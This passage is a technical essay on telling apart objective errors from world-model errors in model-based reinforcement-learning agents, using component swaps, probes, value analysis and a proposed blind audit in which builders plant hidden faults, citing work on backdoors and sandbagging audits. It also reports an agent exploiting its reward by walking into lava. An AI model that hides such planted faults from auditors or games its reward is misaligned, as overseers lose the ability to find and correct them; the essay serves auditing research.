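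These numbers also depend on what the investigator measures. In the varied layouts used for the matched pair, where the long route's value is spread evenly between 5 and 10, agent C takes the short route in 64% of layouts and breaks parcels on 32% of its trips. Either replacement alone lowers this harm rate to 20%, and both together lower it to 0%. Each part's share is 16 percentage points, and the interaction changes sign, to −8 points. A single replacement fixes agent C completely only where the long route is worth more than 7.

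The averages therefore divide the total harm among the parts in a way that doesn't depend on the order of the tests. They can't show how the errors arose or which repair would be easier or safer. The shares may also change if the investigator counts the value head and the policy prior as separate parts, which would require 16 runs instead of four. Reporting the result of every run is better than reporting only the averages.

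### Joining a simulator to MuZero's search

MuZero's search uses the agent's predictions at every move, so a replacement can take effect without retraining. To supply correct dynamics, the experimenter can store a copy of the simulator's state at each node of the search tree. When the search tries an action, the simulator executes it from the stored state, and the representation function encodes the resulting observation as the new node's latent state. If the representation function also needs earlier frames and actions, as it does in Atari, each node has to store those too. With 50 simulations per move, the search needs about 50 simulator steps and 50 encodings, which is practical in a small environment.

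The reward head can make this replacement misleading because it predicts the reward from the latent state before the action. If the penalty arrives on the same step as the breakage, the reward head must also predict the breakage. Agent B's reward head might then leave out the penalty even when every latent state is correct, and the test would wrongly identify its objective as the problem. The simulator should therefore apply the penalty one step later, when the latent state can already show a broken parcel. Dreamer's reward head avoids this problem because it predicts the reward from the state after the action.

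The simulator can easily supply correct rewards, but the value head still reflects the old objective. In the deterministic warehouse, every fast crossing breaks the parcel, so the short route has a true value of 0. Suppose agent A has correct rewards, but its old value head gives 10 to any state before the breakage. A simulation that stops before the breakage returns 10, and one that continues past it returns 0. If more than 80% of the simulations along the short route stop before the breakage, their average exceeds 8 and agent A still takes that route. The experimenter can fix this by extending each simulation to the end of the trip or by retraining the value head on correct rewards.

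The old policy prior can also keep the search away from the long or the short route, so all four runs should use either a uniform prior or one retrained for that run. When He and colleagues compared search in MuZero's learned model with search in the true model, they dealt with both problems by replacing the value head with random play and testing a uniform prior. Their true model presumably supplied true rewards as well as true transitions. If so, their experiment covers the run with both of the agent's own parts and the run with both parts correct, but neither run that replaces only one part.

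### Retraining Dreamer for every run

By the end of training, both errors have shaped Dreamer's actor, so each of the four runs has to train a new actor and critic. In DreamerV2, introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn, and their gradients do not change its latent states. All four runs can therefore start from the same world model.

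In the run with only the dynamics corrected, the actor trains in the simulator. The frozen encoder turns each real observation into a latent state, and the agent's own reward head scores it. A new critic must learn from these scores, because the old one may have an inherited value error. This training takes many more simulator steps than a MuZero search does. *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (2022) tested whether perfect dynamics would solve the problems of agents that train partly on imagined steps, using a simulator that could run whole batches in parallel inside the training loop.

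In the run that corrects only the objective, the actor trains in the agent's own world model, and a new reward head trained on true labels scores the imagined states. The driving agent in *InDRiVE* (2025) is trained with a similar separation. Its world model first learns without task reward while the agent explores, and a reward head for the task is added only in the second phase. An experimenter could attach different reward heads to such a world model without first removing an old one. However, the world model may still produce states that never occur in reality, and Talvitie showed that a reward head's accuracy on real states does not guarantee accuracy on these.

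*InDRiVE* starts its task policy from the policy it used for exploration. The four runs could also start from one exploration policy, if it tries both routes. An actor that starts out strongly favoring the short route might rarely learn that the long one is better. The run with the agent's own parts needs the same retraining as the others. If the harm disappears in that run too, retraining alone was enough to remove it. For ten matched pairs, the test requires 80 retrained agents, plus another 40 if the ten unaltered agents go through the same runs.

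### When correct dynamics make an agent worse

Correcting one part of an agent can expose an error that another part was hiding. Suppose an agent puts the probability of breaking a parcel on the short route at 0.8 and the penalty for breakage at 3. It values the short route at 10 − 0.8 × 3 = 7.6 and takes the long route. If its world model is corrected to give a probability of 0.5, it values the short route at 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 8.5 and starts to break parcels, which the error in its world model had prevented.

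Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) report the closest published case of such an interaction in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings, then practise on short imagined trajectories that start from recorded states. Such methods usually subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain, on the assumption that model errors are the main problem. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true one, retrained the agents and compared their scores on simulated robots, where a score of 100 is roughly expert level.

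| Task and recordings | Existing method, learned model | Existing method, true model | New method, true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
| Running robot, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |

These are averages over six random seeds. The method collapsed on most tasks, although the running robot was much less affected. Sims and colleagues traced the collapse to states that the agent can reach only on the last step of an imagined trajectory, whatever policy it follows. The agent uses the values of these states as training targets but never updates them. If one of these values is too high, the agent learns to head for that state, and the error spreads to the values of other states.

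Two observations support this explanation over model exploitation. First, the agents' learned values were so large that imagined rewards would have had to reach about 10⁸ to explain them, but the rewards stayed below 10. Second, in a simple two-dimensional task, the agent failed even with the true dynamics when its trajectories lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. Supplying correct values for the states at the edge, which made up 0.4% of the states used in training, was enough to solve the problem. The new method in the table counters the overestimates directly by training several value networks and using the lowest estimate.

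Installing the true model also removed the uncertainty penalty, because a perfect model has no uncertainty. Sims and colleagues argue that the penalty had been accidentally suppressing the inflated values. The learned model's errors therefore helped only because they kept in place a penalty the agent needed. An investigator who saw the hopping robot fail with correct dynamics might blame its reward, when the fault was in how the values were trained.

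The same mistake could occur in the four-way test if the actor and critic train on short trajectories. In the runs with correct dynamics, the experimenter should let every trip finish, and should also retrain an unaltered agent in the same way. If the unaltered agent starts to break parcels, the procedure is causing the breakage.

Partly correcting an agent's dynamics model can also leave its behaviour unchanged for reasons unrelated to its reward. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) examined MBPO, a Dyna-style agent, on simulated robot tasks where it usually fails. Several changes reduced its model error, but none improved its policy. An agent that still does harm after a partial correction may have a wrong objective, a remaining model error or a training problem like the one Sims and colleagues found.

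### Repair with reward-free data

Investigators who have recordings of real transitions, but no simulator they can connect to the agent, can approximate the run with correct dynamics only. They can train the world model on the recordings without reward labels, retrain the actor and critic, and see whether the harm disappears. This should fix agents B and C but not A and D, so it cannot replace the run with a correct objective.

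Dreamer suits this method because it has a separate dynamics loss that does not use reward. The experimenter should freeze the encoder and the reward head. If the encoder changed, the frozen reward head would receive different latent states and might score the same parcel differently, so the repair could also change the objective.

Lanier and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that such a repair can work, and their correction network could also be used to plant an error. They first trained agents on four simulated robot tasks for 9 million steps, then changed the physics, for example by adding wind or an outside force, or by reversing the actions. The agents received 40,000 reward-free steps (80 episodes) of expert behaviour from each changed task. With the original model frozen and the old reward head reused, the corrected agents reached high returns and maintained them through 3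 million further updates. Agents with conventionally fine-tuned models sometimes improved at first, but all eventually overfitted to the small dataset.

Each method was run with four random seeds. On a real lane-following robot with reversed controls, only the agents with corrected dynamics completed laps. The reward stayed the same after each change, and the old reward head was still suitable. The experiments therefore show that reward-free data can repair an agent like B, but they did not test whether an agent like A would remain harmful.

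Lanier and colleagues found that recordings of expert behaviour worked reliably, while recordings of random actions worked only occasionally. With 10,000 expert steps instead of 40,000, the correction sometimes overfitted. Their physics changed throughout the task, so experts encountered the change wherever they went. But an expert in the warehouse would take the long route and never show what happens on the wet patch. Recordings for agent B should therefore include many real crossings of the wet patch with parcels, with some breakages and some safe deliveries, as well as ordinary trips along the long route.

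Old recordings can undo the repair. If parcels survive every wet crossing in agent B's stored data but half break in the new data, the model should learn a breakage probability of 0.5*m*, where *m* is the new recordings' share of the wet crossings used in training. The agent switches to the long route only when this probability exceeds 0.2, so new recordings must make up more than 40% of those crossings.

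Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found this problem in DreamerV2 and PlaNet, an earlier agent that plans with a similar world model. Their task had two goals, worth 4 and 2 points. After the agent learned to prefer the 4-point goal, they cut that goal's reward to 1 and continued training only in a small zone around it, which the agent could not leave. An agent that combined this new information with its old knowledge of the task should have headed for the 2-point goal from almost everywhere outside the zone.

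Neither agent adapted to the changed reward. When DreamerV2 kept its old recordings, it continued to overestimate the first goal. When Wan and colleagues cleared the recordings and restarted with 50 random episodes, it learned the correct reward for that goal but forgot the rewards elsewhere. They changed only a reward, but old recordings and forgetting could equally spoil a repair to the dynamics model. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) later found the same failure in regular PlaNet and Dreamer agents.

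*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less drastic way to remove stale data. A new recording displaces only old recordings of similar states. Similarity is measured by a separate network, which learns to place two states close together if the agent can get from one to the other in a few actions. With this change, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted substantially better to local changes in reward. For the robot, recordings of the new crossings would displace the false recordings of the wet patch but leave the recordings of the corridor in place.

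The experimenter should supply the new recordings, because an agent that wrongly expects harm may never collect them itself, as happened with Balloch's Dreamer agent and the safe lava. Before retraining the actor, the experimenter should also check that the repaired model predicts breakages at about the true rate on crossings left out of training. If the model still predicts 0.1, continued harm is no evidence about the objective. If it now predicts 0.5 and the retrained agent still takes the short route, an error in the objective is the leading explanation.

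### The extra loss that MuZero needs

Plain MuZero learns from rewards, so it can learn little from transitions that lack them. Its search could still produce value and policy targets for the new recordings, but that search would rely on the faulty model.

EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), has a loss that compares predictions with real outcomes. It encodes the real next observation and trains the dynamics function to predict a latent state that matches the encoding. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the complete loss with four terms for each imagined step, here in shortened notation:

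$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[\mathcal{L}^{r}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}^{p}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}^{v}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}^{s}\big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert.$$

The first three terms are the losses for reward, policy and value, and 𝓛ˢ is the consistency loss. Only the consistency loss can use a recording that contains nothing but observations and actions. In a repair, the experimenter would keep that term, freeze the representation function and the reward, value and policy outputs, and train the rest of the dynamics function.

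The match isn't exact, because EfficientZero passes the latent states through small additional networks before comparing them. Two states could look alike after this step and still differ in a way that affects the value head. The experimenter should therefore compare the value head's output for the predicted state with its output for the encoding of the real one.

EfficientZero also predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps instead of each step's reward, which would make it harder to replace the penalty for one breakage. Adding only the consistency loss to MuZero avoids this problem. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark of agents that use tree search, tested that combination. The loss was critical with ordinary images and helped slightly in Lunar Lander, where the agent receives a short list of numbers. In tic-tac-toe the loss stayed large, which suggests that a repair based on it could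 fail even in a very simple game.

A decoder could provide another training signal, a reconstruction loss, which also needs no rewards. Guei and colleagues describe reconstruction and consistency as the two main additions for improving MuZero's dynamics. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that a reconstruction loss changed MuZero's performance little, though performance began to improve sooner in most of the environments tested.

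The experimenter should train every agent with the chosen loss from the start. In a plain MuZero agent, a predicted latent state can differ from the encoding of the real observation and still produce correct reward and value predictions. If the loss were added only for the repair, it would remove these harmless differences along with the planted error, and the experimenter couldn't tell which of the two removals had changed the agent's behaviour.

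## Reading the agent's predictions and internal representations

Replacing an agent's parts can take dozens of retrained copies. It takes less work to read what the agent predicted when it chose the short route. The fault is probably in how the agent scores outcomes if its world model predicted a broken parcel, and in the world model if it predicted a safe delivery. No published study appears to have tried this test on a matched pair, so the procedures for the robot are proposals.

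The test should detect the difference between the matched agents built earlier. Agent A has a penalty of 2 instead of 10, and agent B puts the probability of breakage at 0.1 instead of 0.5.

| | Predicted probability of breakage | Predicted reward if intact | Predicted reward if broken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Agent A | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Agent B | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

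### Decoding Dreamer's imagined trips

With a Dreamer agent, the experimenter saves the simulator's state just before the robot chooses a route, encodes the observation, and feeds the actions of the short route into the world model. The model then predicts the whole trip, including the step on which the penalty arrives. Dreamer's codes are random, so the experimenter repeats the prediction many times. With 200 predicted trips, an estimate of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to tell agent A from agent B easily.

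The decoder turns each imagined latent state into an image, and a classifier trained on labelled simulator images counts the broken parcels. Decoded images are often blurrier than real ones, so the experimenter should first test the classifier on decoded images of parcels whose condition is known. If a parcel is too blurred to judge, the experimenter should record the trip as unreadable, not as safe. The simulator supplies the true breakage rate for the same state and actions.

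Next, the experimenter averages the predicted reward separately over trips with and without a breakage. The difference is the agent's learned penalty, about 2 for agent A and 10 for agent B. If a model's predicted trips never include a breakage, the experimenter can encode a real image of a broken parcel and read the reward head's output for that encoding.

The critic's estimate for the start of the short route should be about 9 in both agents, matching the average imagined reward. A mismatch would suggest an error in the critic or values left over from an earlier world model. The experimenter should also use the world model to simulate the long route. If an agent's predictions and rewards give 5 for the short route and 8 for the long one, but it still takes the short one, the fault is probably in its actor.

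The world model's predictions affect Dreamer's actor only through training, so the experimenter should examine the world model as it was while the actor was training. A later version that has learned about breakages may predict harm that never appeared in the actor's imagined trips.

### Probing MuZero's latent states

Standard MuZero has no decoder, but the experimenter can freeze the trained agent and fit a probe to its latent states. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that predicts a label from a network's internal numbers, in this case whether the parcel is broken. Fitting the probe doesn't change the agent, whereas Guei and colleagues trained their decoder together with the agent. The test should use the deterministic warehouse, because MuZero predicts only one latent state for each action.

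The experimenter fits the probe to encodings of real observations, with labels from the simulator, and then applies it to the latent states that the dynamics function predicts. Predicted states can differ from encoded ones, so the probe may misread them. The experimenter can check for this by testing the probe on breakages that every agent should predict correctly, such as a parcel falling off a shelf.

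Fitting the probe directly to predicted states, labelled with what really happened, would be a mistake for agent B. Its predicted state may still record that the robot crossed a wet patch at speed, and the probe could learn from the labels that such crossings break parcels. The probe would then predict a breakage that agent B's model does not.

The investigator can also probe the nodes that the search built before the robot moved. If none of them lies beyond the wet patch, the search never reached the breakage, and the short route's score came from the value head's estimate at an earlier point. The probe would then find no breakage even if the dynamics function can predict it, so the investigator should also unroll the dynamics function along the whole route.

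### When the latent state leaves out the harm

The predicted-harm test can give the wrong diagnosis if the agent's reward ignores breakage. If agent A's penalty for breakage is 0, MuZero's training does not require the latent state to distinguish a broken parcel from an intact one. The probe then finds no predicted breakage, and the investigator blames the world model, even though the wrong reward caused the information to be missing.

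The investigator can catch this mistake by showing the agent a parcel that is already broken. The expected results in the deterministic warehouse are as follows.

| | Probe detects a parcel already broken | Probe detects breakage after an imagined crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, information kept | Yes | Yes |
| Agent A, information lost | No | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No |

Agent B's training rewards penalise breakage, so its latent state should distinguish broken parcels from intact ones even though its model fails to predict the breakage. If the probe fails both times, the encoder may be poor at detecting damage. Probing unaltered agents with the same architecture can help test this. If probes can detect breakage from those agents' latent states, the altered reward is the more likely cause of the earlier failures.

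A reconstruction loss encourages the latent state to keep what is visible, but small details may still be lost. A crack that covers 4 pixels of a 64 × 64 image makes up about 0.1% of it, so leaving it out barely affects the loss. The loss cannot help if the damage is hidden inside a sealed box. A decoder fitted to a frozen agent cannot recover information that the latent state has lost. Training the agent with a reconstruction loss from the start avoids that problem, but produces a different agent from the one under investigation.

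Probes on the encoder's earlier layers may still detect the crack, because those layers stay closer to the original image. Comparing layers can show where the information disappears. However, MuZero's dynamics function receives only the final latent state, so information that survives only in an earlier layer cannot affect its predictions. A successful probe on an earlier layer therefore shows that the network encoded the damage at that layer, but doesn't show that the agent predicted it.

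Giving breakage another consequence might keep the information in the latent state. For example, a broken parcel could leak and slow the robot down. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) supports this idea. The researchers trained agents to move the tip of a simulated robot arm to certain positions, then recovered an accurate model, including the speed of the joints, from the agents' values. The rewards did not depend directly on speed, but speed affects where the arm goes next. A slower robot would similarly reach its rewards later, although the experimenter would have to adjust the values of the two routes for the delay.

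### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can find information that the network never uses. A clear example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a network of about 1.3 million parameters that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, which means it was not given a separate world model. The network, called a DRC, keeps a set of numbers for each square of the puzzle and updates them several times before each move.

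The researchers fitted linear probes to these numbers, then edited the numbers to change what each probe read. If *h* is the network's internal state and *w* the probe's weights, the smallest edit that raises the probe's score to at least α is

$$h'=h+\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\max(0,\alpha-w\cdot h).$$

For example, if *h* is (1, 3) and *w* is (2, 0), the score is 2. Raising the score to 10 changes only the first number in *h*, giving (5, 3). If the network uses the information, its action should change to match the edit.

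| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (F1) | Edits with the intended effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

F1 combines how many cases a probe finds with how often its detections are correct, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The best-case result for box directions counts an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions works without obviously trapping the box. The probe for the next box predicted fairly well, but editing the representation it read seldom changed the network's action.

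An edit can fail even if the network uses the information being edited. Taufeeque and colleagues note that they edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the network still held the old plan. Edits that are too strong can also cause random behaviour. In a later study of the same kind of network, edits based on a closer analysis of the network's parts changed the player's movement 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on the earlier probe. Some of the weak results in the table therefore reflect the editing method.

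For the MuZero robot, the experimenter could edit the latent state predicted after a wet crossing until the probe outputs "broken", then let the search continue. Agent B should switch to the long route, because its reward and value heads penalise breakage. Agent A should still favour the short route. Random edits of the same size would show whether any large disturbance makes Agent B switch. With Dreamer, the experimenter would have to edit the imagined states during training and retrain the actor.

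This is an easier version of replacing the dynamics, but moving the latent state along the probe's direction may not produce a state that represents a realistic broken parcel. The experimenter should compare the edited state with encodings of real broken parcels, and check that the reward and value heads give similar outputs for both. If the latent state no longer encodes breakage, there is no meaningful direction to edit along.

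### Finding plans in a network with no labelled world model

Unlike MuZero and Dreamer, the DRC has no part labelled as a world model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still plans. They looked for predictions of the direction from which the player will next enter each square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it.

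They fitted probes to 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. To measure how much a probe could work out from the puzzle alone, they also fitted probes that received only the puzzle. The probes on the network's internal state did far better. Most of the information about a square was in the numbers for that square, so probes that also read its neighbours did only slightly better.

Together, the predicted directions formed paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues found examples of the network extending paths from both ends and replacing a blocked route. When they made the network wait five steps before moving, its predictions became more accurate during the wait. Over the first 50 million training steps, the network benefited more from extra time to compute as these predictions became clearer.

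They then tried to make the network follow a longer path than it would normally take. They edited the squares on the short path to read "never" and one square on the long path to read the desired direction. They tested this on 200 levels for the player's path and 200 for a box's path, produced by rotating and reflecting 25 hand-made levels of each kind.

| Layer edited | Player's path, probe | Player's path, random | Box's path, probe | Box's path, random |
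|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The percentages are how often the network solved the level by the longer path. Success with random edits varied widely between runs, but the difference for box paths in the third layer is hard to attribute to chance. These results are good evidence that the network's predictions about its own future moves affect what it does. However, the levels were simple, and the evidence that the network compares alternative plans came mostly from individual examples.

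Taufeeque and colleagues were more cautious about that comparison in 2024. They agreed that the network holds a plan that affects its behaviour, but a probe for the value of each plan failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

A later analysis of the network's weights, *Interpreting learned search* (2025), found something closer to such a choice. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined all 96 channels in the network's three layers. A channel is a grid with one number for each square. They identified 59 channels that hold paths, and found small patterns of weights that extend a path from one square to the next. For example, if the channel for pushing a box right is active on one square, these weights activate it on the next square to the right. The weights thus encode where a push moves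 the box, which is part of a transition model. Other inputs stop a path at walls and targets.

The strength of a path's activation works somewhat like its value. When two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing directions, both paths stayed active. Negative activation at an obstacle also spreads back along the path and removes the steps that led there, so another path can replace them.

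To test their labels, they erased the information that groups of channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing the information in 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. They could not label 21 channels, some of which seem to matter on harder levels.

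The researchers have described these findings with varying caution. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, refer to "sort of a value function", and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), a retitled version of the analysis, claims to have found only part of a transition model. These qualifications matter for diagnosis because the network mixes facts about the world with preferences between outcomes.

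The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the strength of a path does not reflect its length. The network tends to choose a shorter path because that path connects to the target first, so its preference for short paths is built into the same weights that encode where a push leads. Conversely, a wall is a fact about the world, but it enters the plan as negative activation, which acts like a low value. When the researchers removed the negative activations, the network ignored a wall. Someone who saw only that behaviour would probably call it a model error, although the researchers had edited the part that resembles a value function.

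An investigator facing an unlabelled agent could still use the method to learn which internal changes alter its predictions and which alter its choices. If an edit changes the agent's predicted outcome, and its choices change accordingly on tasks with different rewards, the edited part probably holds a prediction. If the predicted outcome stays the same but the agent's preference changes, the part probably affects how the agent scores outcomes. Some parts may do both, as in Sokoban, so it may not be possible to say which single part is wrong.

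The same method could be useful for agents whose parts do have labels. MuZero's policy network and Dreamer's actor might contain plans of their own, which would remain even if the world model were replaced. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a different kind of network and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they did not test MuZero or Dreamer. The method would also be harder to apply to a large agent. Hansen and Wang's world model has 350 million parameters, about 270 times as many as the Sokoban network.

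### Recovering a world model from choices

Researchers can also reconstruct the predictions implied by an agent's choices, without searching inside its network. The main theorem of *General agents contain world models* shows that an agent's choices approximately determine the true transition probabilities if it succeeds nearly as often as possible at following many different instructions, each a sequence of smaller goals. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and that the agent observes it fully.

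The method gives the agent choices between two goals that cannot both be achieved. Suppose the robot has to cross the wet patch ten times and can aim for either "at most *k* parcels break" or "more than *k* break". A robot that puts the probability of breakage at 0.5 should switch to the first goal when *k* reaches 5, while one that puts it at 0.1 should switch when *k* reaches 1.

If *P* is a true transition probability and *P̂* the estimate, the error satisfies

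$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where *n* is the largest number of goals in a sequence and δ limits how far the agent's success rate falls below the best possible. With *P* at 0.5, *n* at 51 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of the method recovered the transitions with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely on some goals. However, the paper also proves that nothing useful can be recovered from an agent that only tries to achieve the right outcome on its next step.

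The main theorem recovers the true dynamics because it assumes that the agent is competent in the real environment. For agent B, an investigator would need the paper's other version, which recovers the agent's own beliefs. Both versions assume that the agent pursues the goals it is given. If the agent also prefers intact parcels, it may switch goals at a different point, and the investigator would interpret the difference as a belief about breakage. The usual warehouse robot is also trained on a single reward, so it can't follow goals it is given.

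The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses a world model to make them. The paper also warns that reasoning from interventions can be circular, because assuming that a network should respond consistently to edited facts may already imply a causal world model. This matters less for a matched pair, where the experimenter is trying to locate a known fault and can compare the response with that of unaltered agents.

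### Recovering a world model from values

A value function contains information about likely outcomes as well as rewards. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited one feature of a game at a time and recorded how the critic's value estimate changed. Their model-free agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, in which collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. In 95.61% of the situations tested, the critic gave the highest value when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present. The critic's estimate therefore depended on whether the agent could collect the diamond, not only on whether one was visible.

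Value estimates can also help explain the agent's harmful behaviour. The agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava. Dying this way carried no penalty, whereas each lost point of health reduced the reward by 0.1. The critic's estimate was negative just before the agent entered the lava in about 72% of cases, so ending the game at once would have seemed better than continuing. The behaviour stopped when Naderi and colleagues trained the agent with a penalty of 2 for death.

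These results suggest that the reward encouraged the harmful choice. They do not show that the agent predicted its death, because the critic estimates the value of a situation, not the effect of the next action. In the other 28% of cases, the estimate was not negative, so a wish to avoid future losses is a weaker explanation. A new penalty could also teach an agent to avoid lava even if it had previously failed to predict the lava's effects.

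For the robot, adding water to an otherwise dry route does not distinguish the matched pair. Both critics' estimates should fall from 10 to 9. Editing the parcel as well can separate the prediction from the penalty. Suppose the penalty arrives one step after the breakage, and let *V* be the critic's estimate just before the wet patch, just after a safe crossing, or just after a breakage but before the penalty. Ignoring discounting, a consistent critic satisfies

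$$V_{\text{before}}=pV_{\text{broken}}+(1-p)V_{\text{intact}},$$

so the implied probability of breakage is

$$p=\frac{V_{\text{intact}}-V_{\text{before}}}{V_{\text{intact}}-V_{\text{broken}}}.$$

This gives (10 − 9)/(10 − 8) = 0.5 for agent A and (10 − 9)/(10 − 0) = 0.1 for agent B. If the agent has no penalty for breakage, the fraction becomes 0/0 and its prediction can't be recovered from the values. A small penalty makes the estimate more sensitive to errors in the values. An error of 0.5 in the first value would move agent A's estimate to 0.25 or 0.75, but agent B's only to 0.05 or 0.15.

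Letcher and colleagues developed a general method for this calculation, called P-learning. It starts with the values an agent gives to actions, its policy and its rewards, and searches for transition probabilities that make them consistent. For one state and action, the equation is

$$MP=Q.$$

*P* lists the probabilities of the possible next states, and *Q* lists the action's value for each goal. Each row of *M* gives, for one goal, the reward in each possible next state plus the discounted value of continuing from there.

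The number of goals needed depends on the environment. If there are finitely many states and each action has one certain outcome, almost any single reward function is enough. If outcomes are random and any state may follow, there must generally be at least as many goals as states. Fewer are needed when only a few next states are possible. With two known possibilities, such as a broken and an intact parcel, one goal is usually enough, as in the calculation for the robot. It isn't enough if the goal scores both outcomes alike, as it does for an agent that doesn't care about breakage.

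In the robot-arm experiment, agents trained on four target positions had fairly inaccurate values, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the model recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were close to the best possible on three new goals. In another task, driving a car up a hill, one agent trained on positions and another on speeds. The models recovered from these two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

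That similarity could mean the agents learned nearly the same model. It could also come partly from the type of network used to represent the recovered model, especially since both differed from the truth in much the same way. None of these experiments planted a false belief and tested whether the method recovered it, which is the test that matters for agent B. Letcher and colleagues note that the method does not cover partly hidden environments and that they have not tested it on very large ones.

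P-learning separates beliefs from preferences only if the investigator supplies the rewards the agent itself uses. If the penalty arrives at the same time as the breakage, using the true penalty of 10 gives a breakage probability of 0.1 for both agents, while using agent A's own penalty of 2 gives its correct probability of 0.5. Finding the right penalty is easier with MuZero and Dreamer than with an unlabelled agent, because the investigator can read it from the reward head, provided the head gives sensible outputs for real broken parcels.

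Dreamer already has a world model to inspect, but the method could still help find errors in the critic's values that were inherited from an earlier version of that model. Suppose the experimenter repairs agent B's model so that it predicts a breakage probability of 0.5, and leaves the critic unchanged. The critic's values still imply a probability of 0.1, which shows that they come from the old model. Agent A's critic and world model both imply 0.5, so an outdated prediction can't explain the critic's high value for the short route. The experimenter could make this comparison before retraining either critic, although nobody appears to have tested it on agents with planted faults.

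## Testing a diagnosis on agents whose fault is hidden

Someone who planted a fault knows where it is, and that can influence how they read the evidence. If a probe only sometimes detects breakage in agent A, an experimenter who knows that the penalty is wrong may blame the probe, while one who suspects the world model may take the same result as confirmation. In a blind trial, one team builds the agents and another has to identify the faults without being told what they are. Nobody appears to have run such a trial on objective and model errors, so the design below is a proposal. It borrows from blind audits of language models and from a US government programme on hidden backdoors.

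### Building the agents and hiding the answers

For each agent, the builders toss one coin to decide whether it has an objective error and another to decide whether it has a model error. On average, a quarter of the agents have both faults and a quarter have neither. Fixed quotas would be worse, because investigators who knew there were five agents of each kind could work out the last few by elimination.

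The agents should all break parcels about equally often, or investigators could use the harm rate to identify the fault. Agents A and B in the matched pair already do, because the predicted probability of breakage times the penalty is 1 for both. An agent with both faults could have a predicted probability of 0.25 and a penalty of 4, so it too would break parcels on 40% of trips. An agent with neither fault needs another reason to break them, such as an encoder that misses the water on 80% of trips, which gives the same harm rate but a slightly lower average return. These decoys test whether investigators blame the objective or the world model whenever they see harm.

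Only one version of each starting agent should enter the trial. With two versions, investigators could subtract one set of weights from the other and see which parts differ. The builders should make all the versions and confirm that they pass the acceptance checks before tossing the coins. If they dropped agents that failed the checks after the toss, the fault that is harder to plant would become rarer in the trial.

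Before the investigators receive any agents, the builders give the answers to a referee and decide how to classify borderline cases. For example, an inherited value error should count as a model error, because repairing the world model and retraining the agent removes it. The investigators also write down their decision rules. One possible rule is to attribute the harm to the dynamics if correcting the dynamics halves the harm rate, and to the objective if correcting the objective halves it. This rule works for agents A and B, but it fails for the agent with both faults, whose harm rate falls only to 30% with correct dynamics and to 25% with a correct objective.

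At every level of access, the investigators have the simulator and know the intended reward.

| Level | What else the investigators receive | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent's actions in any situation they set up | New floors, the beam, scrap |
| Predictions | Outputs of the world model, reward head and value head | Comparing predicted and real breakages |
| Full | The weights, and enough computing power for retraining | Probes and replacing parts |

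Those diagnosing the agents submit an answer for each agent at one level before moving to the next, and learn their results only at the end. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) likewise told their auditors nothing about the results between two phases of an audit.

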